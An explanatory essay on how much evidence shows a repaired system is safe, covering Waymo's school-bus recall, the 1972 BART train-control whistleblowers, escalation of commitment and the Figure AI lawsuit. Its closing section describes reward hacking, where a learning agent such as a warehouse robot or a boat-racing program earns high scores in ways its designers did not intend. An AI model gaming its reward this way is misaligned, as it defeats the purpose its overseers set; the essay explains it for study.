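Engineers who repair a system many times can look at its whole history rather than at one clean run. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, proposed a way to do this in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964). He divided total failures by total running time and plotted this average rate against total running time. For several kinds of equipment, the points fell close to a straight line with both axes logarithmic. The average rate after time T is then proportional to T^(−α), where a larger α means faster improvement.

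Suppose a machine fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours, and α is 0.4. By 10,000 hours it will have failed about 80 times, so its average failure rate will have fallen from one in 50 hours to one in 126. The current rate is lower still, because the average includes the early hours, when failures were more frequent. In Duane's model the current rate is (1 − α) times the average, or one failure in about 210 hours.

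The machine does improve, but the improvement becomes very slow. If it stayed on the same line, it would reach one failure in 10,000 hours only after about 158 million hours of running, or 18,000 years on a single machine. The line holds only if people keep finding and removing faults at the same pace, and it doesn't show which faults remain.

Data from IBM help explain the slowdown. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams estimated how often individual faults in large IBM products caused trouble. About a third of the faults would each appear, on average, once in 5,000 years of use on one machine. Only about 2% would appear as often as once in five years or so. Removing one of these common faults prevents as many failures as removing a thousand of the rarest ones. Adams was asking whether customers should install every correction in advance. He had reason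 to doubt it, because most of the faults would never affect a given customer and a correction can introduce a new fault.

That reasoning depends on failures doing little harm. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about twice a year somewhere in a fleet of 10,000. An owner can restart a crashed office computer, but if the fault makes a car drive past children getting off a bus, its rarity on any one car is less reassuring.

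In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing is not a practical way to confirm that software meets the strictest safety targets. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running day and night, it would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models did not remove the need for such long tests. Nor did running several separately written programs side by side, because engineers would have to show that the programs rarely fail together, which takes just as much testing.

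Cars have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it still takes a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet covering two million miles a week would need more than two and a half years to drive that far, and its developers would probably change the software many times in that time.

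More modest predictions need less evidence. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993 that if we start with no idea of a program's failure rate, and it then runs for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini studied the common practice of introducing autonomous vehicles on a small scale and expanding as safe operation accumulates. They concluded that this practice is largely sound in the right circumstances, and calculated how much confidence each stage can justify. A company can use such results to decide whether to run 50 cars for another month, which is much easier than deciding whether to run 50,000 for ten years.

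A repair complicates this, because the earlier record belongs to a different version of the system. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*, Littlewood, Kizito Salako and colleagues (2020) showed that assessors can be too optimistic about a new version if they reuse their old beliefs about its predecessor. This can happen even when the new version is certainly better, which makes the approach seem cautious.

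A partial repair can make a program safer and also make clean runs weaker evidence that the fault is gone. In an invented example, an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a program contains a fault that would make it fail once in 1,000 runs. A repair makes any such failure ten times rarer without removing the fault, and the new version then completes 5,000 clean runs. If the engineer still used the old failure rate, they would conclude that the fault is almost certainly absent, because it would have had only a 0.7% chance of staying hidden. At the new rate it had a 61% chance of staying hidden, so the probability that it is still there is 38%. The expected failure rate is about 1 in 26,000 runs, not the 1 in 150,000 that the old rate implies.

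### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Waymo traced its school-bus problem to a software change. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now classify a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

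On 22 September, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus in Atlanta. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

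Waymo's driverless cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025, and on 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. By the district's account, Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the problem. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one of those five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

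It was too early for the district to call these violations proof that the update was not working. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 videos end on 14 November, and Waymo did not finish the rollout until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The violations do count against Waymo's assurance, which it gave on the first day of a rollout that took almost two weeks.

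The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

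On 1 December a Waymo car passed another Austin bus as students were boarding. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. This violation was much stronger evidence about the repair, because every car had received the update two weeks earlier.

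In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. The company brought two cars and worked with them for four hours, but two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Such a session can record how different buses and their lights appear to the cars' sensors, which was at least part of its purpose, but it could not have shown that a rare fault was gone. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the two cars would have made 240 approaches. A fault that appears once in 5,000 encounters would have a 95% chance of not appearing in any of them.

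Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. The remedy was the November update, which the cars already had, so the recall did not change how they drove. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, misses this when he counts the update and the recall as two failed attempts at a fix. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he has a stronger objection to Waymo's explanation of the fault. The company said that the cars slowed or stopped and then moved off too soon, but he writes that in many of the videos the car did not visibly slow down.

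Waymo's figures are consistent with a second cause. In the filing, it tied 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven of them had another cause, had led to no citation, or had not yet been matched to the fault. If some had another cause, the update could have fixed the fault and cars would still have passed school buses.

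### A car that stopped and then received the wrong answer

One violation in January 2026 had a different immediate cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, also passed the bus. There was no crash.

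An engineer assessing the November update could reasonably exclude this violation, because the car stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it false information. But the district had asked for cars that stay stopped while children are boarding, and by that standard the violation counts in full. The update also did not remove the car's need to consult a person. If the car had identified the school bus and its active signals with confidence, it would not have needed to ask. A rule to stay stopped until the stop arms folded in would have kept the car safe even after a wrong answer.

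In the same incident, the evidence Waymo needs depends on what it claims to have repaired. Engineers can replay recorded encounters to test the narrow claim that the software no longer treats a stopped school bus as something the car is blocking. The claim that the cars no longer pass stopped school buses is broader, because it also covers the cameras, the remote assistants and any faults nobody has found yet. A company can have good evidence for the first claim and offer it, perhaps sincerely, to people who are asking about the second.

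### NHTSA reopens the question

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), a formal review of whether a recall worked. In its summary, NHTSA reports "a large number" of incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Most of the incidents it had identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The agency has not yet concluded that the remedy failed. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

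The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

A majority of incidents can come after a repair even if the repair removed most of the problem. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before a repair, and the repair cut them by 70%, from ten a month to three, there would be 24 more over the next eight school months, a majority of the total. A growing fleet would also add to the later count. NHTSA's finding does show that the update did not end the problem.

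The public also cannot check how large the majority was. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which examined the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA listed eight citations from the Austin district but kept confidential the total number of incidents and the number that Waymo reported. Most of the violations that school districts had made public by mid-January happened before the update was complete, so NHTSA's majority probably includes many incidents that Waymo reported.

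### What the Austin counts can show

The Austin figures allow a rough version of the designers' calculation. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than its total in November. About eight weeks passed between 17 November and mid-January, and holidays probably took up three of them. At the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about eight in the remaining five weeks or so. If the update had cut the rate by 90%, there would have been fewer than one.

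Five violations are about 75 times as likely if the update changed nothing, with eight expected, as if it cut violations by 90%, with 0.8 expected. Someone who considered only these two possibilities and started out 99% sure of the 90% cut should by then have been about 57% sure of it. A cut of about half fits the count slightly better than no change. The numbers are small, and one of the five violations was the remote assistant's mistake, but they make it hard to believe that the update had removed nine-tenths of the violations in Austin.

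That conclusion would not hold if Waymo's cars were meeting many more buses, and the company was expanding its service in Austin at the time. If its cars met five times as many stopped school buses per week in December as in October, five violations would be roughly what a 90% improvement per encounter should produce. An increase that large in so short a time seems unlikely, but the violation counts don't rule it out.

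NHTSA asked for the missing number. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate:

- the chance that a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus it meets
- how much the November update reduced that chance
- whether the chance is higher or lower than for a human driver

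Waymo itself could work these out. If its fleet met, say, 3,000 stopped school buses a week, it would have 15,000 encounters in five weeks, enough to test for a fault as rare as the one in this section's opening example.

Going without a citation from the end of March to early November would be good evidence that something Waymo did had worked, provided that Austin's cameras and ticketing worked as before and Waymo's cars still drove near the city's school buses. That period had roughly 20 school weeks, so the 95% upper bound on the citation rate would be 3/20 per week, or about one every seven weeks. That is a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025.

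It would be poor evidence that the November update worked, though, because violations continued for at least two months afterward and Waymo credits "improvements" in general. Citations also miss some incidents. Waymo learned of the first event it tied to the fault from its own monitoring, and it received no citation for that event. In cities whose buses have no cameras, a car could pass a stopped bus without anyone reporting it.

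### The whole fleet's crashes and one recurring fault

Waymo also pointed to its wider safety record, saying that in cities where it operates, its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. In the recall filing, Waymo said that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

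If the cars really are that much safer, they have prevented many injuries, and the school-bus fault had not caused any that Waymo knew of. But an overall crash rate is a very poor way to detect a fault like this one. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 500. If one of its cars then injures a child at a school bus, the fleet has 101 and is 4.95 times safer than human drivers instead of five times. The rate would hardly change even if the fault were quite likely to injure another child next year.

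The wider record also includes miles driven with older software, since Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release in which the fault appeared. As Koopman argues, miles driven with earlier versions are doubtful evidence about the current one. They are some evidence about Waymo's engineering, because a company that has released many safe versions is more likely to release another, but they include no encounters between the new software and a school bus.

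The lack of collisions is weak evidence for a similar reason. If one illegal pass in 200 injured a child, there would still be an 86% chance that 30 passes would injure no child. Waymo's sensors may make the true risk much lower, but they cannot detect a child through a bus. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Reports of that crash did not mention a school bus fault, but it shows that cars with working sensors can still hit a child.

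Comparisons with human drivers around school buses also lack a count of how often each car meets a bus. Drivers of all kinds pass Austin's school buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's 24 violations were a tiny part of the problem. Koopman replies that Waymo had only about 200 cars there, which makes 12 violations per 100 cars, while he estimates that roughly 1% of human drivers in the area had been caught. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and may meet many times as many school buses as a private car, which could account for much of the difference.

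His point about repeat offences is harder to answer. An Austin police official said that about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Some may not have met another stopped bus, but many presumably became more careful. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so in effect the same driver had committed the offence two dozen times, including after the company said it had corrected the behaviour.

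The overall record is most relevant to the district's request for a pause. If Waymo had taken its cars off the road for eight hours a day, many of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, and if the company's figures are right, more of them would have been injured. Waymo could fairly weigh that against the risk at school buses. But it had other options. Koopman suggests the cars could have avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. Either measure would have kept most of the service running while Waymo collected enough encounters to find out whether the repair had worked.

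## Why warnings inside the organisation do not stop the system

Austin's school district had to judge Waymo's repair from a handful of violations. People who work on a system can read its test results and often see a fault much earlier. But their warning stops the system only if it reaches someone who can order a halt and that person acts on it. Sometimes nobody writes the warning down, each department holds only part of it, or it goes no further than someone who can't order a halt. The person who can may also hear the warning and overrule it.

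Three engineers at San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) criticised its automatic train control for up to three years. BART fired them in March 1972. Seven months later, a train under automatic control ran past the last station on its line.

### A control system with no prototype

BART was a new electric railway with 75 miles of track and 34 stations. Its planners wanted computers to run the trains at up to 80 mph, 90 seconds apart. Equipment beside the track sent speed commands, and electronics on the train read them and set the speed. An operator rode on board, but the cab had no display of the intended speed because the designers expected the operator to step in only during emergencies or major disruptions.

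A public district with a board of 12 directors owned BART. The district hired a consortium of three engineering firms, known as PBTB, to design the system and supervise its construction. In 1967 Westinghouse Electric won the $26 million contract for train control. According to *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (Hickman, 1994), Westinghouse was the lowest bidder and had no prototype of the system it proposed. PBTB had built a test track for suppliers' equipment, but a successful trial did not count towards winning a contract.

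PBTB reported directly to the board, and BART's own staff had little rail transit experience with which to check its work. Train control accounted for less than 2% of the project's cost of about $1.5 billion, but the trains could not run as planned without it.

### Three engineers in two departments

Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer in BART's maintenance section, spent ten months working with the Westinghouse group that was developing the train control and came to doubt that it would succeed. From April 1969 he raised his concerns with his superiors in conversation and in five memorandums. In one he predicted that, once BART was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. He also thought that BART could not adequately monitor the work and was relying on PBTB, which was not set up to do so either.

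Max Blankenzee, a programmer who joined him in 1971, also wrote memos about the train control. His managers gave vague spoken replies and warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in the construction section, objected to how BART and PBTB were supervising the installation and testing of control equipment. He also thought the opening dates BART was announcing were obviously unrealistic.

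These details come from Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. He worked from more than 40 letters, memos, articles and reports but did not interview the participants, and he openly sided with the engineers. BART's managers refused to give him their reasons, so there is little record of what they thought.

The maintenance managers heard that the design would keep failing, and the construction managers heard that nobody was supervising the tests properly. Each complaint made the other more serious, because an unreliable design needs thorough tests, but neither section was in charge of the contract.

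BART had a small safety group. Until April 1972 it sat within the operations department and depended on the expertise of colleagues who were under pressure to open the railway. In May, BART moved it into the finance department. The move made the group more independent but took it further from the people who understood the equipment. BART did not create a separate safety department with substantial technical responsibilities until July 1975.

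The engineers had put their warnings in writing, but their managers gave no significant response. If a manager had been required to answer Hjortsvang's prediction in writing, they would have had to say which part was wrong, and somebody else could have checked the answer.

### The board hears the warning

The three engineers took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a board member, in November 1971. They approached him in confidence, according to *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, an encyclopedia entry. Gordon Friedlander, who covered BART for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reported that Hjortsvang explained this as a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention. Hjortsvang felt the worst thing Helix could do was go public.

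Helix gave the whole board and BART's top managers a report, and then told the press about the dispute. Edward Burfine, a consulting engineer, presented the criticisms at a public meeting in late February 1972. Representatives of PBTB and Westinghouse defended their approach, but Unger does not record their arguments. The board backed BART's management by ten votes to two, or eight to two by another account.

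A director without engineering training had some reason to vote that way, because two large engineering companies that knew the design in detail contradicted an anonymous report. But both companies were defending their own work. The board could have asked independent engineers to examine the system before it opened, as the California Senate did a few months afterwards.

BART's managers then set out to identify the engineers, who falsely denied having prompted Helix's intervention. On 2 or 3 March (accounts differ), BART told all three to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons. Hjortsvang said that the general manager, B. R. Stokes, accused them of disloyalty. The California Society of Professional Engineers took up their case, but BART's top managers declined to meet its representatives.

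### The train that did not slow down

BART opened its first section, between Oakland and Fremont, on 11 September 1972, almost three years late. Fewer than half the cars had been adequately tested before leaving the yard, and none had completed a full test of the train control.

On 2 October, a crystal oscillator, which supplies a steady reference frequency to other circuits, failed on a train approaching Fremont, the end of the line. The failure made the train's equipment misread a speed command, and the train went through the station too fast. It ran into a pile of sand that BART had put there in case a train overran. Several passengers were injured, but the sand limited the harm, as it would have done whatever the cause of the overrun.

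The designers had relied on a "fail-safe" principle, under which a failure should leave the train stopped or otherwise safe. At Fremont, a failed component made the train go faster than it should have. The NTSB's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973) recommended abandoning the principle and managing safety through systematic analysis instead.

People had raised several different concerns before the accident, and only one closely matched its cause:

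| Warning | What happened | Match with Fremont |
|---|---|---|
| Hjortsvang: failures would stop a train every 3.5 hours in full operation | Severe disruption in the first nine months | No. This train failed to slow down |
| Bruder: poor supervision of installation and testing | Cars entered service without full train-control tests | Partial. It concerned the tests, not this fault |
| Hazard analysis, 1971: a train could receive too high a speed command | A train misread a command and went too fast | Close |
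| Acceptance test, 1972: the system could fail to detect a train | The state regulator required manual separation of trains | No. This was a different fault |

Hickman reports that PBTB had not followed up the 1971 finding before the accident. That warning was in a formal analysis of the relevant equipment, and it did not depend on a member of staff bypassing their superiors.

The engineers were right that the train control had serious problems, but nothing in Unger's account suggests that they predicted the oscillator failure. Better testing might not have revealed it either. An oscillator can work throughout a test and fail a month later, so the testers would have had to make it fail deliberately and watch what the train did.

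Hjortsvang's prediction is hard to check. In a 14-hour service day, one failure every three and a half hours would mean four a day, or 20 in a five-day week. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, sampled BART's weekly records from August 1973 to August 1974 and found an average of eight delays longer than ten minutes. Those delays had many causes besides train control, and the figure leaves out shorter stops. BART was also running only part of the planned service that Hjortsvang's prediction covered.

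### What outsiders could make BART do

The California Public Utilities Commission had the legal power to require safety changes at BART, but it assigned staff to the railway only part-time before the railway opened. It required the 1972 acceptance test, which showed that the detection system could miss trains under certain conditions. According to *Public Utilities Commission Review of Rapid Transit Safety* (Cooney and McCleary, 1977), the Commission then made BART keep trains apart manually. A computer system later took over that job with the Commission's approval, and BART had to modify it in 1974 before trains could cross under the bay. In this case the warning did restrict the system, because the Commission received the test result and could withhold permission to run the service.

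The engineers' own complaints reached the state more slowly. On 19 June 1972 the professional engineers' society sent the California Senate a report on BART. The state's Legislative Analyst, A. Alan Post, began an investigation from that report, but he did not publish his findings until 9 November, after the railway had opened and the train had overrun at Fremont. A panel of three senior engineers reported to the Senate the following January. Both reviews broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns. Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* also described findings by the research institute Battelle that train detection could become unsafe if several circuits failed together.

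The reviews did not remove every hazard. In January 1975 a train hit a maintenance vehicle that the detection system could not register, and the collision was fatal. The Commission then increased its BART staff from two to six.

BART's managers were right that automatic train control could work. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1976 that automatic protection prevented collisions and derailments better than manual methods. It also found that train-control equipment caused no more than its share of breakdowns across the transit systems it studied. By 1977 BART had a good recent safety record, which Cooney and McCleary attributed partly to the Commission. Some of BART's early problems did pass, but only after the regulator had repeatedly imposed changes, and more changes were to follow.

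The three engineers sued BART for $885,000, claiming breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. Blankenzee also alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief. The IEEE asked the court to rule that an engineer's contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, and that an employer who fires an engineer for fulfilling that duty breaks the contract.

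Soon afterwards BART offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000, or about 8% of the claim. The engineers accepted because they were short of money and their false denials had weakened their case. The court therefore never ruled on the IEEE's argument. In 1978 an IEEE society gave the three men its first award for public service, with $750 each.

### Why people put more into a failing plan

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Barry Staw tested one explanation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played finance executives. Half chose which of two company divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the others read that somebody else had chosen. The students then learned that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and they divided another $20 million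 between the two divisions.

Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it an average of $13.07 million. When somebody else had chosen it, they gave it $9.43 million. After good results, the averages were $9.18 million for students who had made the choice and $8.35 million for those who had not. Any extra need for money after bad results was the same whoever had chosen the division, so it does not explain the difference. Staw concluded that people who felt responsible were trying to justify their earlier decision.

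Later tests gave mixed results. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek found little sign of the bias in seven comparisons involving 365 participants. In *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues noted that people who choose a division normally get the one they prefer, whereas people assigned a predecessor's choice often do not. Their experiments suggested that this preference accounts for at least part of the effect. If so, a new manager who likes the old plan may be as reluctant to abandon it as the person who started it.

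Sunk cost, or money already spent that cannot be recovered, can have a similar effect without any personal responsibility. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether to spend $1 million on a new aircraft after a competitor had produced a better one. 85% said yes when the company had already spent $9 million on the project, compared with 17% when it had spent nothing. The $9 million was gone whether or not the project continued, so it should not have affected the decision to spend another $1 million.

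Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed information-systems auditors for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000) and estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects showed some escalation. The best predictor was the completion effect, in which people push harder as the end seems near. A model based on this effect correctly classified more than 70% of the projects that escalated and more than 70% of those that did not. However, the auditors described the projects from memory and already knew how they had turned out. In separate experiments, Keil and colleagues found that higher sunk costs made participants in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore more willing to continue a troubled software project.

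At BART, the managers and directors had approved the contracts, most of the money had gone, and the railway was nearly finished. These conditions encourage escalation, but nobody recorded what the directors were thinking when they voted. They also had good reason to finish, because a completed railway was worth far more than an incomplete one. The engineers were not asking BART to abandon it. The mistake was to let the cost of further delay decide whether the train control was ready for passengers, which was a separate question.

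Deadlines make that mistake easier to make. A manager who postpones an opening is certain to be criticised, but one who ignores a warning will be blamed only if something goes wrong. Suppose one warning in ten would lead to an accident if ignored. A manager who overrules all ten will seem to have been right nine times. But if an accident does 100 times as much harm as a delay, overruling all ten does ten times as much harm as heeding them. The manager therefore learns the wrong lesson from experience, as people do from a run of near misses.

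Nobody can halt a complex project for every complaint, and some warnings are wrong. The managers at BART could have checked Hjortsvang's number without believing it, by asking for the failure rates behind it and comparing them with the results of running the equipment.

### The deaf effect

Keil and Daniel Robey used the term "deaf effect" in *Blowing the Whistle on Troubled Software Projects* (2001) for cases in which somebody reports bad news and the decision-maker fails to act on it. They drew on interviews with auditors, whose job includes reporting trouble. Researchers call a different problem, employees keeping quiet, the "mum effect". An organisation that encourages people to speak up may solve that problem and still have decision-makers who fail to act on what they are told.

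For *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson ran a role-playing experiment in which they varied the credibility of the person who brought the bad news. Participants took the news more seriously when it came from a credible messenger, and were less willing to continue the project. Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur found in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (2016) that decision-makers were less likely to ignore a messenger they saw as a partner than one they saw as an opponent.

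People who cannot check the facts themselves are sensible to give more weight to a credible source. This becomes a problem when the organisation itself lowers the messenger's standing for reasons unrelated to the facts. BART's managers had told Blankenzee not to make trouble, which made anonymity attractive. But anonymity made it harder for the directors to question the engineers or judge how much they knew. Once Helix had gone to the press, a manager could easily see the engineers as opponents.

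Similar criticisms carried more weight when they came from the Legislative Analyst and from a panel that included Bernard Oliver, a former president of the IEEE. This was partly because of the reviewers' standing, but they also reported after the Fremont accident and had the time and access to collect much more evidence than the three engineers could present.

### Four mechanisms and a test of them

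Barkett and colleagues put such failures down to the way organisations work rather than to individual bad judgement. From earlier research they take four mechanisms that help people come to accept a danger:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove that the system is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
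- Structural secrecy means that specialised departments and layers of reporting keep information from people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs as a regulator and the industry it oversees grow closer, until trust replaces checking.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate these four with Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and argue that all four are present in AI development. Companies are racing one another, and people treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write, apply and enforce many of their own safety rules, which Barkett and colleagues compare with the certification work that the FAA delegated to Boeing.

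BART is a useful test of the paper's four mechanisms because it is not one of the paper's cases. It had clear production pressure, and its engineers' knowledge was split between departments. Outside oversight was also weak, but the cause was the regulator's small staff and little experience of transit rather than a close relationship with BART. False assurance from prior success fits worst, since the train control had not carried passengers before September 1972. BART's managers ignored their engineers even without a run of lucky escapes to reassure them, so an organisation can dismiss a warning when not all four mechanisms are present.

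A larger weakness is the choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues selected three exceptionally well-documented failures, and investigators produce records like these only after a disaster. They acknowledge that their cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". Suppose that 800 of 1,000 organisations have all four mechanisms, and that ten of the 1,000 suffer a disaster, eight of them from the 800. A researcher who studied only the disasters would find the mechanisms in 80% of them, but the chance of a disaster would be 1% whether or not an organisation had the mechanisms.

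Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, so the mechanisms are less likely to be peculiar to three famous accidents. But researchers cannot use such common mechanisms alone to identify the organisations heading for disaster. To measure the risk, they would need to follow organisations with and without the mechanisms and count the serious failures in each group.

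The paper is also inconsistent about where the warnings stopped. It says that in all three cases people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled, but in its account of Three Mile Island, the relevant information never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to act on it. The difference affects the remedy. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and let them bypass managers under pressure to ship. That would have helped Hjortsvang, who had a definite objection and got no proper answer, but it would do less for a control-room operator who deals with a small anomaly informally and never thinks of it as an objection.

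### The Figure AI lawsuit

In a current dispute, a warning allegedly went directly to a company's top management. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots for general work. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Ngo (2025) notes in *Engineer says he was fired* that investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months earlier, 15 times its value in early 2024.

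According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel alleges that he told the company's leaders, among them its chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots could hit hard enough to break a person's skull. He also alleges that a robot left a gash in a stainless steel door. His lawyers say that Figure fired him in September, days after he made his "most direct and documented safety complaints", as Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports. His lawsuit alleges that the company rejected several of his proposals because it was hurrying to bring a robot to market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

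Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, that his allegations were false and that it would discredit them in court. These reports date from the first days of the case, before any court had ruled on either side's account.

If Gruendel's version is right, the outcome was not due to a missing record or a lack of access to senior people, because he documented his complaints and took them to the chief executive. Figure's version would mean that the timing was a coincidence or that his complaints were part of a wider disagreement about his work. The timing is only weak evidence for his claim, since a safety chief may raise concerns every few weeks as part of the job, and almost any dismissal would then come soon after one.

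A verdict would not necessarily show whether the robot was dangerous, either. The case depends largely on why Figure dismissed him, and punishing someone for a warning can be unlawful even if the warning proves mistaken. As with the invented warehouse robot, the safety question is what would stop a malfunctioning machine from hitting somebody that hard. Figure could answer it with measurements of the robot's impact force and tests of its safeguards, whatever the court decides.

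## When training strengthens the failure

BART's train control stayed the same while its managers ignored their engineers. A control system that learns can get worse during a similar delay, because further training may teach it to repeat the failure.

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat high-scoring actions. Training works against a dangerous action only if that action lowers the score. Developers can therefore be right that an agent is still learning, even when more training won't correct the failure.

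### Three kinds of learning error

Suppose the warehouse robot learns in this way and drives into the staff walkway during training. It could do so for at least three reasons, and further training would affect each differently.

The robot may enter the walkway because it is exploring. Early in training, it hasn't yet learned which movements work, so it tries many that don't. If entering the walkway lowers its score, training will make the robot do so less often. This is a real teething problem, and a supplier who gave up after every such error would never have a working robot. The supplier only needs to keep people out of the way until the robot has learned.

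The robot may have met a situation that was absent from its training. Perhaps everyone it trained around was standing, and then a packer crouched to pick up a box. More of the same training won't correct this error, because none of it includes crouching people, but the robot's average score can still keep rising. The supplier has to add crouching people to the training or add a safeguard that works without recognising them.

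Or the reward may favour the error. If the robot earns points for deliveries per hour and loses none for using the walkway, which is the quickest route, each quick delivery teaches it to go that way again, so more training strengthens the error. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the well-known example of a program in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

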